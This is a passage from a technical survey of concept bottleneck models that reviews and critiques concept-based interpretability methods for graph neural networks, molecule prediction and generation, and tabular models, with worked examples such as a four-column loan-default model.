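The bottleneck did not meaningfully reduce accuracy, and it helped on large graphs with Kruskal's algorithm. The better stopping decisions may come from the new layer rather than the concepts.

To turn f into formulas, the researchers used the software behind Logic Explained Networks. The software lists the combinations of concept values that lead to each output, then merges and simplifies them. One formula gives a node colour 2 if it has a neighbour with colour 1, has no neighbour with colour 2, and either already has a colour or has priority to receive one. When applied to the predicted concepts, the formulas were almost exactly as accurate as f.

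Accurate formulas were sometimes incorrect. In two of five runs without a penalty on the weights of f, the formula for colour 5 left out a condition about colour 1, but the formulas as a whole were still about 99% accurate. Training did not reveal the omission because some combinations of concepts never occurred in it. Georgiev and colleagues then penalised large weights and removed every concept whose weights summed to less than half of the largest sum. With these changes, all the formulas were correct in four of five runs.

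The concepts also helped locate errors. Whenever the network got worse at predicting "has priority", it got worse at almost every other concept, because a node that receives its colour at the wrong time changes what its neighbours see later. A model always given the true value of "has priority" learned the colouring almost perfectly. A decision tree fitted to the true concepts never used "colour 5 seen", so that concept was unnecessary.

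Georgiev and colleagues left out shortest-path algorithms, whose rules need sums and minimums that yes-or-no concepts cannot express. They also knew the algorithm when they chose the concepts. The formulas recover an already known rule, which makes these tasks a good test of the method, but a chemist who wants to know why a molecule is toxic has no such rule from which to derive the concepts.

### Subtrees as concepts

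*Revealing Combinatorial Reasoning of GNNs via Graph Concept Bottleneck Layer* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) generates candidate concepts from the graphs themselves. (The similarly named "Graph-CBMs" of Xu and colleagues, from 2025, link image concepts in a graph and do not take graphs as input.) The method starts from the Weisfeiler-Lehman test, which checks whether two graphs could be identical. Each node begins with a label, such as its chemical element, and in every round adds the sorted labels of its neighbours to its own. After k rounds, the label describes a tree of height k, with the node at the root, its neighbours below it, their neighbours below them, and so on.

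Message passing collects information in the same pattern. A graph isomorphism network (GIN) can distinguish the same graphs as the test can. Niu and colleagues use a four-layer GIN as g and build the bottleneck in five steps.

1. Write down the subtree at every node of every graph, for each height from 1 up to the number of layers.
2. List the different subtrees and count how often each occurs in each graph.
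3. At each height, keep the 64 subtrees with the highest information gain.
4. Score every graph on every subtree kept. These scores are the concept labels.
5. Train the GIN to predict the scores from the graph and, jointly, a sparse linear f to predict the class from the predicted scores.

Information gain is the uncertainty about the class minus the uncertainty that remains once the subtree's count is known, both measured as entropy:

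IG = H(class) − H(class | count).

Suppose five of ten molecules are toxic, and a subtree occurs in four of the toxic ones and in no others. The uncertainty about toxicity starts at 1 bit. It falls to zero among the four molecules with the subtree and to 0.65 bits among the other six, one of which is toxic. The gain is 1 − 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.61 bits. As published, the procedure computes this from the class labels of the whole dataset. In cross-validation, the test labels will therefore influence the choice of concepts unless step 3 is repeated on each training portion.

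Step 4 scores each subtree concept by the cosine similarity between the graph's count vector and a vector with 1 for that subtree and 0 elsewhere. This equals the subtree's count divided by the Euclidean length of the count vector. With counts (3, 4, 0), the length is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the three concepts score 3/5 = 0.6, 4/5 = 0.8 and 0.

These scores show how prominent a subtree is among all the subtrees of that height, not how often it occurs. Counts of (3, 4, 0) and (6, 8, 0) give the same scores, although the second graph contains every subtree twice as often. If the counts are (3, 4, 12), the length of the vector is 13 and the second concept's score drops from 0.8 to 0.31, although its count is still 4. A score of 0.31 therefore doesn't mean that the subtree is probably absent.

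Niu and colleagues compared the model with 23 others on ten datasets. One was GraphTrail, a 2024 post hoc method that, like GLGExplainer, describes a trained network with logical formulas over subgraphs. Another was the classical subtree kernel, which compares graphs by their subtree counts without a neural network.

| Accuracy | Subtree kernel | GIN | GraphTrail | Concept layer | Concept layer with embeddings |
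|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG (molecules) | 87.4% | 89.4% | 87.4% | 93.5% | 93.6% |
| DHFR (molecules) | 82.4% | 82.6% | 77.2% | 85.7% | 86.1% |
| PROTEINS | 74.4% | 76.2% | 73.5% | 75.3% | 76.8% |
| COLLAB (collaborations) | 78.5% | 79.3% | 67.3% | 82.4% | 82.8% |
| Mean of all ten datasets | 73.5% | 75.5% | 74.3% | 79.2% | 80.2% |

The basic concept layer beat GIN on every dataset except PROTEINS. But the comparison favours the concept layer, because Niu and colleagues tuned the training settings of their own model and ran the others with default settings. They also added shortcut connections to their GIN.

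A program can compute the exact scores of a new graph as easily as those of a training graph, so f could use them directly and g would be unnecessary. If the predicted scores classify better than the exact ones, the extra accuracy comes from leakage. The kernel's lower accuracy is only weak evidence of leakage, since the kernel uses all subtrees and a different classifier. Fitting the same f to the exact scores would test for leakage directly, but Niu and colleagues do not report doing so.

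Replacing the most informative subtrees with randomly chosen ones lowered accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points on four datasets. The small drop suggests that almost any large set of subtrees would do, although the paper presents it as evidence that the selection matters. If almost any large set would do, the weights of f are weak evidence of which structures the task requires.

### What the language-model embeddings add

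The last column of the table comes from a version that treats subtrees as words and graphs as sentences. A small language model learns a vector for each subtree from the other subtrees that appear with it. The score is the cosine similarity between the subtree's vector and the sum of all subtree vectors in the graph. Related structures, such as two rings that differ by one nitrogen atom, can now have similar scores.

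This raised accuracy by one percentage point on average. Training the language model took 11 hours on COLLAB, the largest dataset timed, compared with about 16 seconds on DHFR. The bigger drawback is that a high score for a subtree no longer means the graph contains it, because similar subtrees also raise the score.

On two large datasets where one class is rare, this version reached AUCs of 88.8% and 86.2%, compared with 84.6% and 80.6% for GIN. AUC is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 50%. Niu and colleagues also offer a proof that concept models must do better on such data. In one step, they conclude that an ordinary network can hardly tell the two classes apart. GIN's AUC would then be near 50%, which contradicts their own results.

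### Corrections to the subtree model

With the basic version, Niu and colleagues edited the predicted scores of misclassified DHFR molecules, which corrected 12 of them and raised accuracy from 85.7% to 87.3%. No new errors could appear, because they edited only the scores of molecules they knew to be misclassified.

For the version with embeddings, they changed the weights of f instead, which alters the model for every molecule and is not an intervention in the usual sense. They calculated the size of the change from misclassified molecules.

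| Weights changed | Errors corrected | New errors | Accuracy (86.1% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 20 | 11 | 6 | 86.8% |
| Concept 42 | 8 | 5 | 86.5% |
| Both | 15 | 8 | 87.0% |

Changing both concepts corrected 15 molecules, fewer than the total of 19 from changing each separately (11 and 8). These results show some overlap between the two concepts and no synergy, but Niu and colleagues write that changing both corrected more molecules than the separate changes combined, and conclude that the concepts work in synergy.

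### Can a person read a subtree?

A subtree's code is exact, but most people would find it hard to read. For example, "1,(2,13)(3,123)" describes a tree of height 2. The root has label 1 and two neighbours, labelled 2 and 3. The neighbour labelled 2 is next to nodes labelled 1 and 3, and the neighbour labelled 3 is next to nodes labelled 1, 2 and 3. A patient reader can decode this, but not the code for a tree of height 4, which extends four steps from the root.

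The code also doesn't record when two entries are the same node. It only lists the labels found by following a node's connections. The 1 next to node 2 above, for example, is the root again. In a ring of six identical nodes, every node has two neighbours, each of which has two neighbours, and so on. The same is true in two separate triangles of these nodes, so all the codes are identical at every height. A subtree therefore does not always show what kind of ring an atom belongs to, or whether it belongs to one at all, which a chemist would want to know.

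To make the concepts readable, Niu and colleagues trace each subtree back to its original atoms and draw them. In the DHFR dataset, whose molecules may block the enzyme dihydrofolate reductase, concept 20 was part of a purine ring and concept 42 was part of a pteridine ring. Biochemists know both structures from drugs that block this enzyme. This is encouraging, but the researchers made the match themselves, and they call it a human evaluation without reporting any participants. With 64 subtrees at each of four heights, somebody would have to inspect up to 256 drawings, so naming the concepts is again a problem.

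They also measured interpretability on two datasets in which the atoms that explain the label are known. The two subtrees with the highest information gain identified these atoms with an AUC of 91.2% for solubility and 83.6% for benzene rings, compared with 80.5% and 75.3% for the best other method. The solubility result depends heavily on using only two subtrees, since the AUC falls to 72.8% with ten. More importantly, this test uses only the selection in step 3 and no trained network, so it shows that information gain can find relevant atoms but not what the finished model relies on.

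### Descriptors that chemists already use

*GlassMol* (Rivera, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the naming problem by starting from properties that already have names. It uses RDKit, an open-source chemistry program, to compute 200 descriptors for each molecule. A descriptor is a number derived from the structure, such as how many times a certain group of atoms occurs, or LogP, which estimates how much better the molecule dissolves in an oily solvent than in water. GPT-4 then picks the 40 most relevant descriptors based on a description of the task, such as predicting liver injury. It is given no class labels, so its selection cannot overfit to them, whereas selection by information gain can.

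The rest is a standard concept bottleneck with joint training and λ = 1. The first part of g is either a graph network or a small language model that takes the molecule as a line of text. The output predictor f is linear, so a user can see how much each concept adds to a prediction.

Rivera and colleagues tested the bottleneck on 13 datasets covering toxicity and how the body absorbs and breaks down drugs. They split the data so that test molecules had different core structures from training molecules. With the language model, the bottleneck improved AUC on all 13 datasets, by 0.057 on average. With the graph network, it raised AUC on nine, left it unchanged on one and lowered it on three, for an average gain of 0.012.

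| Dataset (graph network) | AUC without concepts | AUC with GlassMol |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption in the gut (HIA) | 0.768 | 0.867 |
| Liver injury (DILI) | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Bioavailability | 0.615 | 0.572 |
| Transport out of cells (Pgp) | 0.899 | 0.861 |
| Blocking a heart channel (hERG) | 0.790 | 0.695 |

Rivera and colleagues say that the gains are largest for toxicity, but their results do not support this. On the three toxicity datasets, the graph version gained 0.032 on one, tied on another and lost 0.095 on hERG, its worst result on any dataset. Blocking the hERG channel can disturb the heartbeat, so a builder who needs this prediction should not assume that an interpretable model will perform as well.

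Descriptors chosen by GPT-4 did better than random ones, and those chosen by Llama-3-70B, an open model, did about as well as GPT-4's. Adding noise to the concept labels hardly changed accuracy. Rivera and colleagues call this robustness, but it would also happen if the prediction depended little on the concepts' exact values. They checked the explanations on two molecules by comparing the highlighted parts with another neural network's importance map. They did not test interventions.

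RDKit can compute the 40 descriptors for any new molecule too, so a linear model on the exact values is again the natural comparison. If the linear model predicts equally well, it is the better choice, because its concepts are never wrong. If GlassMol predicts better, the builder should find out what information its concept values contain beyond the descriptors.

### Concepts in words

In a citation network, each node is a paper with a title and abstract, and in a social network it may be a user with posts. The topics of such texts have no exact definition that a program could check. *Exploring Concept Subspace for Self-explainable Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses short phrases such as "Hidden Markov Models" as concepts and relies on language models to propose and label them.

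Han and colleagues trained their own model to match graphs with text, as CLIP does with images. An existing model, GraphCLIP, did slightly better than theirs on two of the five test datasets but considerably worse on the other three. They sampled 1,000 nodes from each of five networks of medical papers and online products, and asked GPT-3.5 to list ten concepts for each node and its surroundings. They trained a graph network to place each neighbourhood close to its own concepts and far from others in a space defined by a fixed text model. They then froze the network so that training on the class labels of later tasks could not change g.

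For a new dataset, GPT-3.5 generates phrases from the class names and sample nodes. A filter removes phrases that are too long or nearly identical to another phrase or a class name, since a concept called "spam" would explain little about why a message is spam. Training with a sparsity penalty then selects 30 phrases. Each phrase's concept value is the cosine similarity between the phrase's vector and the neighbourhood's vector. Here f is a small neural network with hidden layers, so users can see which phrases are active but can't read their effects from the weights.

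On five datasets with ordinary splits, the model's F1 score was between zero and about four points below the best competitor's. F1 combines precision and recall, and here it gives each class equal weight. The model did much better against its competitors when the mix of classes changed between training and test. When some classes were twice as likely to enter the training data, its F1 on Reddit was 43.7%, while no other model exceeded 17.1%. The other models' balanced accuracy there was close to 50%, the level of guessing between two classes. On Cora, a citation network, a plain graph network still had slightly better balanced accuracy, 64.0% against 63.0%.

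Random changes to the training edges also did little harm. On WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles, perturbing 30% of the edges lowered F1 from 68.8% to 66.1%. Han and colleagues attribute this robustness largely to the frozen g, which the perturbed edges cannot change. So the robustness may come from pretraining as much as from the concepts.

Han and colleagues tested for leakage by replacing the phrases with meaningless ones, such as "1" and "99". On ordinary splits, accuracy dropped sharply when there were few concepts but came close to that of the real phrases when there were many, so a long list of concept values can carry task information whatever the concepts are called. When the mix of classes changed, the meaningless concepts failed at every list length. They recommend using 30 to 50 concepts. Replacing the phrases with meaningless ones is a stricter test than choosing subtrees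 at random, because a random subtree is still a real property of the graph.

The test supports the phrases as a group, but not the label of any single node. GPT-3.5 produced the initial labels, and no person checked whether "Hidden Markov Models" is active for the right papers.

### Generating molecules from concepts

*Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks* (Balaji, Kumar and Varshney, 2026) presents a model that outputs a graph, whereas all the models above take one as input. The model is a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress molecules into vectors and rebuild them, and can then turn random vectors into new molecules. It has a concept layer between the vector and the decoder, so g maps the vector to concepts and f maps the concepts to a molecular graph.

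The concepts are MACCS keys, a standard list of yes-or-no questions about substructures, such as whether a molecule contains a four-membered ring. RDKit computes the answers for the roughly 134,000 small molecules in the QM9 dataset and for every generated molecule. A user can change a concept and use RDKit to check whether the new molecule matches the change.

With a concept layer, the generated molecules resembled real ones more closely. A standard measure of the distance between the two groups fell from 6.60 to between 4.49 and 6.14, depending on the set of concepts. About 70% of the generated molecules were chemically valid, compared with 74% without concepts. The predicted concepts matched the generated molecule only 62% to 71% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time for a concept that half of all molecules have.

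Steering was also weak. The next table compares the bottleneck with a simpler model that receives the desired concepts as an extra input. It shows how often a requested change appeared in the new molecule, counting invalid molecules as failures, and how many other concepts stayed the same when one was switched on.

| Concept set | Switched on: simpler model / bottleneck | Switched off: simpler model / bottleneck | Others unchanged: simpler model / bottleneck |
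|---|---|---|---|
| 10 keys | 16% / 32% | 30% / 47% | 78% / 55% |
| 10 uncorrelated keys | 25% / 32% | 44% / 57% | 75% / 63% |
| 35 keys | 15% / 18% | 27% / 27% | 79% / 71% |
| 35 uncorrelated keys | 15% / 14% | 45% / 32% | 79% / 73% |

With ten concepts, the bottleneck changed the target concept as intended more often than the simpler model, but it also changed more of the other concepts. With 35, this advantage mostly disappeared. One reason is that substructures depend on each other, so changing a single key can specify a molecule that cannot exist. Balaji and colleagues therefore also steered towards the most similar combination of keys in the training data. With the 35 uncorrelated keys, this raised the bottleneck's success rate at switching a concept on from 14% to 25%, compared with 19% for the simpler model.

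They suspect that leakage explains much of the remaining failure, and the number of distinct molecules the model produces supports this. Ten yes-or-no concepts allow only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, but the model with the first set of ten keys produced about 5,800 different valid molecules from 10,000 random vectors. The decoder must therefore receive more information than ten yes-or-no answers, for instance through the exact size of each concept value, and it can keep using that information after a user changes an answer.

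## Tables: defining concepts when the columns already have names

A bank's table may have one column for monthly income and another for monthly loan payments. A concept called "income" would only copy the first column. But a loan officer wants to know what share of the applicant's income goes to loan payments, which has to be calculated from both columns. A useful concept in a table combines several columns, or picks out a range of values, in a way that matches how an expert thinks about the case.

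The 40 molecular descriptors in GlassMol form a kind of table row, and chemists had already defined and named each one. Most tables come without such a list of higher-level properties. Researchers have obtained these properties by writing conditions on the columns, by reusing the rules of an existing expert system, and by letting a network learn a function of a few columns.

### Concepts as conditions on columns

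*Concept-Based Explanations for Tabular Data* (Pendyala and Choi, 2022) defines a concept as a condition that is true or false for each row, such as "age < 25" or "education = doctorate". A condition can also join several columns with "and". A program can label the rows for each concept, as it can label rings in a molecule.

They applied these concepts to tabular data post hoc, using Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a method from image research.

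1. Collect rows that meet the condition and rows that do not.
2. Run both groups through the trained network and record the activations a(x) at one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups of activations. The unit vector v at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the rows that meet the condition, is the concept activation vector.
4. For a row x, compute the sensitivity S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v, where h maps the activations to the score of the class under study.
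5. Average S(x) over all rows of that class.

Suppose the layer has two units and v = (0.6, 0.8). A row with gradient (2, −1) has sensitivity 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, and a row with gradient (−1, −0.5) has sensitivity −0.6 − 0.4 = −1.0. The average is −0.3, so a small step towards the concept lowers the class score on average over these two rows.

Step 1 is difficult because changing one column can make a row unrealistic. Setting the age to 22 in existing rows to get more examples of "age < 25" would produce some 22-year-olds with a doctorate and thirty years of work experience. Pendyala and Choi therefore trained CTGAN, a generative model for table rows, to produce realistic ones. They describe training a separate generator on each group or, more simply, training one on the whole table and sorting the generated rows by whether they meet the condition. Because the generator learns from the same table,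 it can supply more rows for a rare group but no new information about that group.

### What the conditions revealed about a trained network

Pendyala and Choi explained TabNet, a neural network for tables that picks a few columns to process at each of several steps. Their first dataset had a million training rows, labeled by a known rule that sets the class to 1 if the first two columns have opposite signs and 0 if they have the same sign. Neither column alone helps predict the class.

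The scores agreed with the rule. "X1 > 0 and X2 < 0" and "X1 < 0 and X2 > 0" had positive scores for class 1 and negative scores for class 0, and the signs were reversed for the two same-sign conditions. For two irrelevant conditions, "X5 > 0" and "X10 < 0", the linear classifier in step 3 did no better than guessing, so Pendyala and Choi discarded their vectors after a statistical test. Both conditions are easy to read from the input, so the failure suggests that the network had dropped those columns by that layer. However, the classifier can also fail when the network does represent a concept, because the rows that meet the condition may form several separate clusters in the activations that no single flat boundary can isolate.

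The second dataset was Adult Income, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The five concepts were being under 25, coming from Mexico, being female, coming from India and holding a doctorate. The share of low earners in the training data falls from the first concept to the last, and the TCAV scores followed the same order.

This result shows that the network learned the pattern in the data, but not that it responds to the named column. Rows of people under 25 also differ from other rows in education, marital status and working hours, and the vector for "age < 25" picks up all these differences. The concept being tested is therefore "looks like the row of someone under 25". A user who wants to know the effect of age alone can change the age column and see how the prediction changes, which is easier than computing a vector.

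Pendyala and Choi also tried drawing every column independently and uniformly from its range. On Adult Income, the accuracy of the linear classifiers then varied widely between runs, so the vectors were unreliable. Rows from CTGAN gave the same ordering of concepts as real rows. On the synthetic table, where the columns are independent, uniform values worked as well as the original ones. Anyone adapting the method to a new table should therefore generate examples that preserve the relationships between columns.

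They then used the TCAV scores to test fairness, counting a classifier as fair at a given layer if its scores for "female" and "male" are equal. They compared this test with demographic parity, which requires the model to predict a high income equally often for both groups. As they trained networks on data with smaller and smaller gaps between the groups, the difference in TCAV scores also approached zero. Unlike demographic parity, the test can be run at each layer to find where a bias enters.

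When two conditions are exact opposites, the same boundary separates their rows, so the second vector is the first one reversed. The two scores are then S and −S, which are equal only if both are zero. Computing one score is therefore enough, and the mirror-image results for women and men count as one finding.

### Concepts from the rules of an expert system

TCAV leaves the network unchanged, so nobody can correct a concept and see a new prediction. *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge* (Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) had already built concepts into a network for tables, called JOEL, which detects fraudulent payments. Its first layers and a "semantic layer" form g, which predicts patterns such as "suspicious items". A decision layer, f, uses those predictions to predict whether the payment is fraudulent. JOEL has the same design as the model Koh and colleagues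 published that year, with g and f trained jointly.

Fraud analysts helped write the list of concepts, so the names match the way they review a payment. The labels came from an older system of hand-written rules. The team made 300 links between rules and concepts, and a program used them to label about 9.3 million transactions. For example, the rule "user tried n different cards last week" is linked to "suspicious customer" and "suspicious payment", so a transaction that triggers the rule gets both labels.

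Unlike "age < 25", a concept such as "suspicious customer" has no exact definition, and a rule that fires is only a sign that it applies. The old rules were also written to catch fraud, so they rarely supplied labels for reassuring concepts such as "good customer history". Three in-house experts therefore labelled another 1,561 transactions by hand. Further training on such expert feedback improved concept prediction by about 13.57%. A follow-up, *Weakly Supervised Multi-task Learning for Concept-based Explainability* (2021), combined the rule-based and human labels during training. This improved fraud detection over training on the few human labels alone, with little or no decline in concept prediction.

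Anyone who reimplements JOEL should check its concept loss. The printed formula is

L_C = −Σᵢ cᵢ log ĉᵢ,

which has no term for concepts that are absent. If the true values are (1, 0) and g predicts (0.9, 0.9), the loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.11, although the second prediction is badly wrong. A model that predicts every concept for every payment would have a loss of zero. The usual loss for yes-or-no concepts also includes −Σᵢ (1 − cᵢ) log(1 − ĉᵢ), which adds 2.30 in this example.

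Balayan and colleagues concede that training on concepts doesn't guarantee that the network uses their meaning. They chose among their 71 trained models by how well they detected fraud, and used concept accuracy only to break ties. This is sensible for a payment company, but it favours models whose concept values carry whatever helps the decision, including leaked information.

### TabCBM and its claim to the first definition

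Both approaches need someone who can state the concepts. *TabCBM* (Zarlenga, Shams and colleagues, 2023) instead trains a network to find them. According to *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024), it defines a concept as a nonlinear function of a subset of correlated columns. The network learns which columns belong together and how to combine them, then predicts the target from the resulting concepts. It can train with labels for only some of the concepts, or for none.

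In September 2022, Pendyala and Choi published conditions on columns that are, by any ordinary standard, a definition of a high-level concept in tabular data. Zarlenga and colleagues' later claim to have given the first such definition is therefore not literally true. TabCBM was also not the first concept bottleneck for tables, since JOEL already passed its decision through a layer of named concepts.

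TabCBM's definition is still more general than the earlier ones. A condition such as "age < 25" is a function of a subset of columns, but it has only two values and a formula that a person wrote down. TabCBM's definition also covers functions that take intermediate values and that nobody knows how to write down. It therefore allows concepts to be discovered, but someone has to work out afterwards what they mean.

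In reported experiments on synthetic and real tables, TabCBM predicted the target about as well as existing methods or better. It also recovered known concepts, including in synthetic datasets modelled on single-cell RNA sequencing, which measures the activity of thousands of genes in each cell. Intervening to correct mispredicted concepts improved its predictions of the target.

The recovery result needs the most careful reading. Researchers can measure recovery only if they know the true concepts, which they did for the gene-like data because the data were synthetic. In a table of real cells, the true concepts are unknown. Success on synthetic data shows that the method can find functions of grouped columns when they exist and determine the target. It is weaker evidence that the concepts it finds in real cells correspond to anything a biologist would recognise.

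*Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez, 2024) presents a model that found four of five predefined concepts in electronic health records without using concept labels. The most predictive concepts may not match what an expert has in mind, so the model proposes several alternative sets, and the expert picks the one that makes most sense. *DiConStruct* (2024), another paper on fraud detection, warns that concepts learned without supervision are more likely to be meaningless, so labels from experts may be worth collecting. Fraud analysts labelled 2,643 transactions for its evaluation.

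### Four columns and two concepts

This example illustrates the definition with a small model, simpler than TabCBM's own architecture. A bank wants to predict which applicants will fail to repay a loan, and its table has four columns: monthly income, monthly loan payments, years in the current job and years at the current address.

Each concept has a mask, a list of ones and zeros that selects its columns. The mask (1, 1, 0, 0) selects income and payments, and (0, 0, 1, 1) selects the two durations. Each concept also has a function of its selected columns. With σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, the two functions are

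debt burden = σ(10 × (payments / income − 0.4)),

settled = σ(min(years in job, years at address) − 2).

The output predictor f is linear and predicts default if 3 × debt burden − 2 × settled − 1 is above zero.

| Applicant | Income | Payments | Years in job | Years at address | Debt burden | Settled | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,000 | 1,500 | 1 | 6 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| B | 6,000 | 3,000 | 1 | 6 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
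| C | 6,000 | 1,500 | 5 | 4 | 0.18 | 0.88 | −2.21 |

Although A and B differ in two columns, they have the same concepts because B both earns and pays twice as much as A. The model predicts default for both and repayment for C.

In a trained model, g would contain two small networks in place of the two formulas. The builder would see the masks and scores but have to work out the concepts' names. One way is to sort the rows by a score and compare the values of the masked columns at the top and bottom. Another is to plot the score against pairs of masked columns. Lines of equal debt burden would run through the origin, showing that the concept is a ratio.

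The example also separates a concept from two things that people often confuse with it.

| | What it is | For applicant A | How a person can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected feature | An input column that the model uses | Income of 3,000 | Edit the column |
| Feature interaction | A dependence of one column's effect on another column | No value for a single row | Change the model |
| Concept | An intermediate variable computed from columns | Debt burden of 0.73 | Replace the value and let f recompute |

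Income and payments interact. Raising the payments from 600 to 1,500 adds 0.30 to the ratio at an income of 3,000 but only 0.15 at an income of 6,000. A list of interactions would include this pair, but the officer couldn't learn from it whether a particular applicant's burden is high. Concepts also need not involve interactions. The average of three blood-pressure readings is a reasonable concept, though each reading has the same effect on it whatever the others are.

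Feature selection corresponds to the mask alone. *InterpreTabNet*, a variant of TabNet, penalises overlap between the masks of different steps during training, then uses GPT-4 to describe in words what each set of columns may capture. But a mask contains only column names. "Income and payments" could refer to a ratio, a difference or two separate thresholds, and a language model given only the mask has to guess which.

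### What training has to prevent

With a full set of concept labels, the illustrative model is an ordinary concept bottleneck, and the loss from Koh and colleagues is enough to train it. Without labels, the task loss alone allows several useless solutions. For example, if the first concept could use all four columns, it could output the probability of default, and f would copy it. The model would be accurate, but the concept wouldn't explain how it reached its prediction.

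A builder can rule out some of these solutions with extra terms. For masks m₁ to m_k, one possible loss is

L = L_Y + α Σⱼ |mⱼ| + β Σ_{i<j} mᵢ · mⱼ + λ Σ_{j labelled} L_C(ĉⱼ, cⱼ).

The second term counts the selected columns, which keeps concepts small. The third counts the columns that each pair of concepts shares, which discourages duplicate concepts. The last term applies only to concepts with labels. In the loan example, the masks select four columns in total and share none, so the two middle terms add up to 4α. If both concepts used every column, they would add up to 8α + 4β.

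Limiting the size of a mask works against the aim of grouping correlated columns. Suppose two genes rise and fall together almost perfectly. Once the mask contains one, adding the other hardly improves the prediction but adds a penalty of α, so training will drop one of them, and which one may depend on the random start. Before naming such a concept, a builder should retrain from several starting points and list the columns that correlate strongly with those in the mask.

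Masked columns still need a value. Setting income to zero does not hide it, because some people have an income of zero. If every column is first shifted to have a mean of zero, a masked entry equals the column's average, which is usually less misleading. Even then, some information about income may reach the concept through other columns, such as the size of the loan payments.

Partial labels bring back the problem Koh and colleagues saw in side channels. If "debt burden" has labels and a second concept has none, the second can also encode debt burden whenever its mask allows. The β term helps by penalizing shared columns, but the second concept can avoid the penalty by using correlated columns instead.

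### Correcting a concept when the inputs are readable

Unlike a photograph, a table lets a person who finds a wrong entry correct the input itself. If applicant A's payments are really 600 a month, the person should change that column. The ratio falls to 0.2, the debt burden to 0.12, and the sum to −1.18, so the model predicts repayment.

Changing a concept directly is useful when every column is correct but the concept that summarizes them is still wrong. Suppose applicant A has been in the current job for only one year, but worked for the same employer for a decade before taking a year off. The table has no column for this earlier employment, so the officer sets "settled" to 1. The sum drops from 0.66 to 3 × 0.73 − 2 − 1 = −0.81, and the model now predicts repayment. The correction affects the prediction only through the "settled" concept.

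Before correcting a concept learned without labels, the officer has to know what a value of 1 means. The task loss doesn't fix the direction, because f can flip the sign of its weight, so one training run may produce "settled" and another "unsettled". Researchers using synthetic data know the true concepts and can match each learned concept to one of them before correcting it, but an expert using a real table has to work out the meaning and direction from examples. Gains measured on synthetic data are therefore best read as an upper estimate.

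Concepts in a table are often correlated, so a model can use a correction to one concept to update the others. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) does this by representing the concepts with a multivariate normal distribution. For example, suppose two raw concept scores each have a mean of −1 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. If a person changes the first score from −1 to 2, the expected value of the second becomes −1 + 0.8 × 3 = 1.4, and the second concept switches from probably absent to probably present. The paper reports more effective interventions on synthetic tables and natural images. The update relies on the correlation being the same for the new row as in the training data. For an applicant who doesn't fit that correlation, correcting one concept would make the other wrong.

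### Why not use a tree?

Many practitioners would object that tables already have interpretable models. A decision tree tests single columns in sequence, and a reader can follow the path to each prediction. An additive model computes ŷ = b + Σⱼ sⱼ(xⱼ), with a separate curve sⱼ for each column that a reader can plot and inspect. *XNNTab* (Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) proposes a neural network that gets its concepts from a sparse autoencoder, but notes that people choose trees and linear regression when interpretability is key. *TabNet* (2019) also grants that trees are highly interpretable in their basic form.

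This objection is hard to answer for the four-column loan table. A tree that splits one column at a time can only approximate the debt burden boundary, payments / income = 0.4, with steps, because the boundary is a sloping line. An additive model on the raw columns cannot represent the ratio exactly either. But the bank can give the tree the ratio as an extra column. The exact formula makes a trained g unnecessary, as with the descriptors in GlassMol.

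A single decision tree is usually not the most accurate model, though. Pendyala and Choi note that ensembles of trees dominate most applications on tables, but a prediction summed over hundreds of trees has no single path to follow. A fair comparison for a concept model therefore includes a single small tree, an additive model and an ensemble. If the small tree is about as accurate as the ensemble, a neural concept model adds little on that table.

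*Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shen, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) combines concepts with trees by using a sum of small trees as f, so a reader can follow how the predicted concepts lead to the output. The questions in the trees stay readable even when g, which predicts the concepts, has to be a large network.

The case for learned concepts is stronger for gene expression, where a row has thousands of columns, many of them correlated. A decision tree on such a table is still short enough to read, but which genes appear in it is partly accidental. If two genes are nearly interchangeable, a slightly different sample of patients can change which one is at the top of the tree. Additive models have a similar problem. When two columns are identical, the weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) give the same predictions, so we can't tell from the data which weights are right.

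A concept that averages the group avoids this choice and can also be more accurate. Suppose 25 genes all reflect the same process in the cell, and each measurement adds independent noise with a variance of 1. A tree that splits on one of these genes uses a measurement with all of that noise, while the average has a noise variance of only 1/25 = 0.04. If the noise in any two genes instead has a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the average is 0.3 + 0.7/25 = 0.33, which is still only about a third of the variance for a single gene.

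Wide tables are also hard to read. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, point out that a person takes in a picture at once but must read a 500-column row one value at a time, which soon exceeds the capacity of working memory. They argue that a few related columns are easier to grasp when presented as one unit. They also cite user experiments in which clear feature weights made people worse at noticing a faulty model, so readable inputs do not ensure that people can check the output. They ran no new experiment themselves, and whether grouped columns help people catch errors in tables remains to be tested.

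Grouping columns helps only if people can understand the groups. A mask of 300 genes is no easier to read than the original row unless a biologist recognises the set. Biologists already keep lists of genes that act in the same process, so a model builder can compare each mask with those lists, or use the lists as the masks and learn only the functions.

When defining a concept, the values matter as much as the columns. An applicant learns little from "debt burden" without knowing that payments above 40% of income count as heavy. Karolczak and Stefanowski recommend "prototypical parts", which restrict a few columns to typical ranges, but they report that nobody has yet extracted such parts from tables successfully. Until then, a builder can at least publish each concept's columns with the ranges they take among the highest- and lowest-scoring rows.

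## Tables: extracting concepts from a trained network

A bank or hospital may already have an accurate network for its tabular data, or it may have no expert who can list the concepts in advance. In either case, developers can start from a trained predictor and search its hidden layers for concepts.

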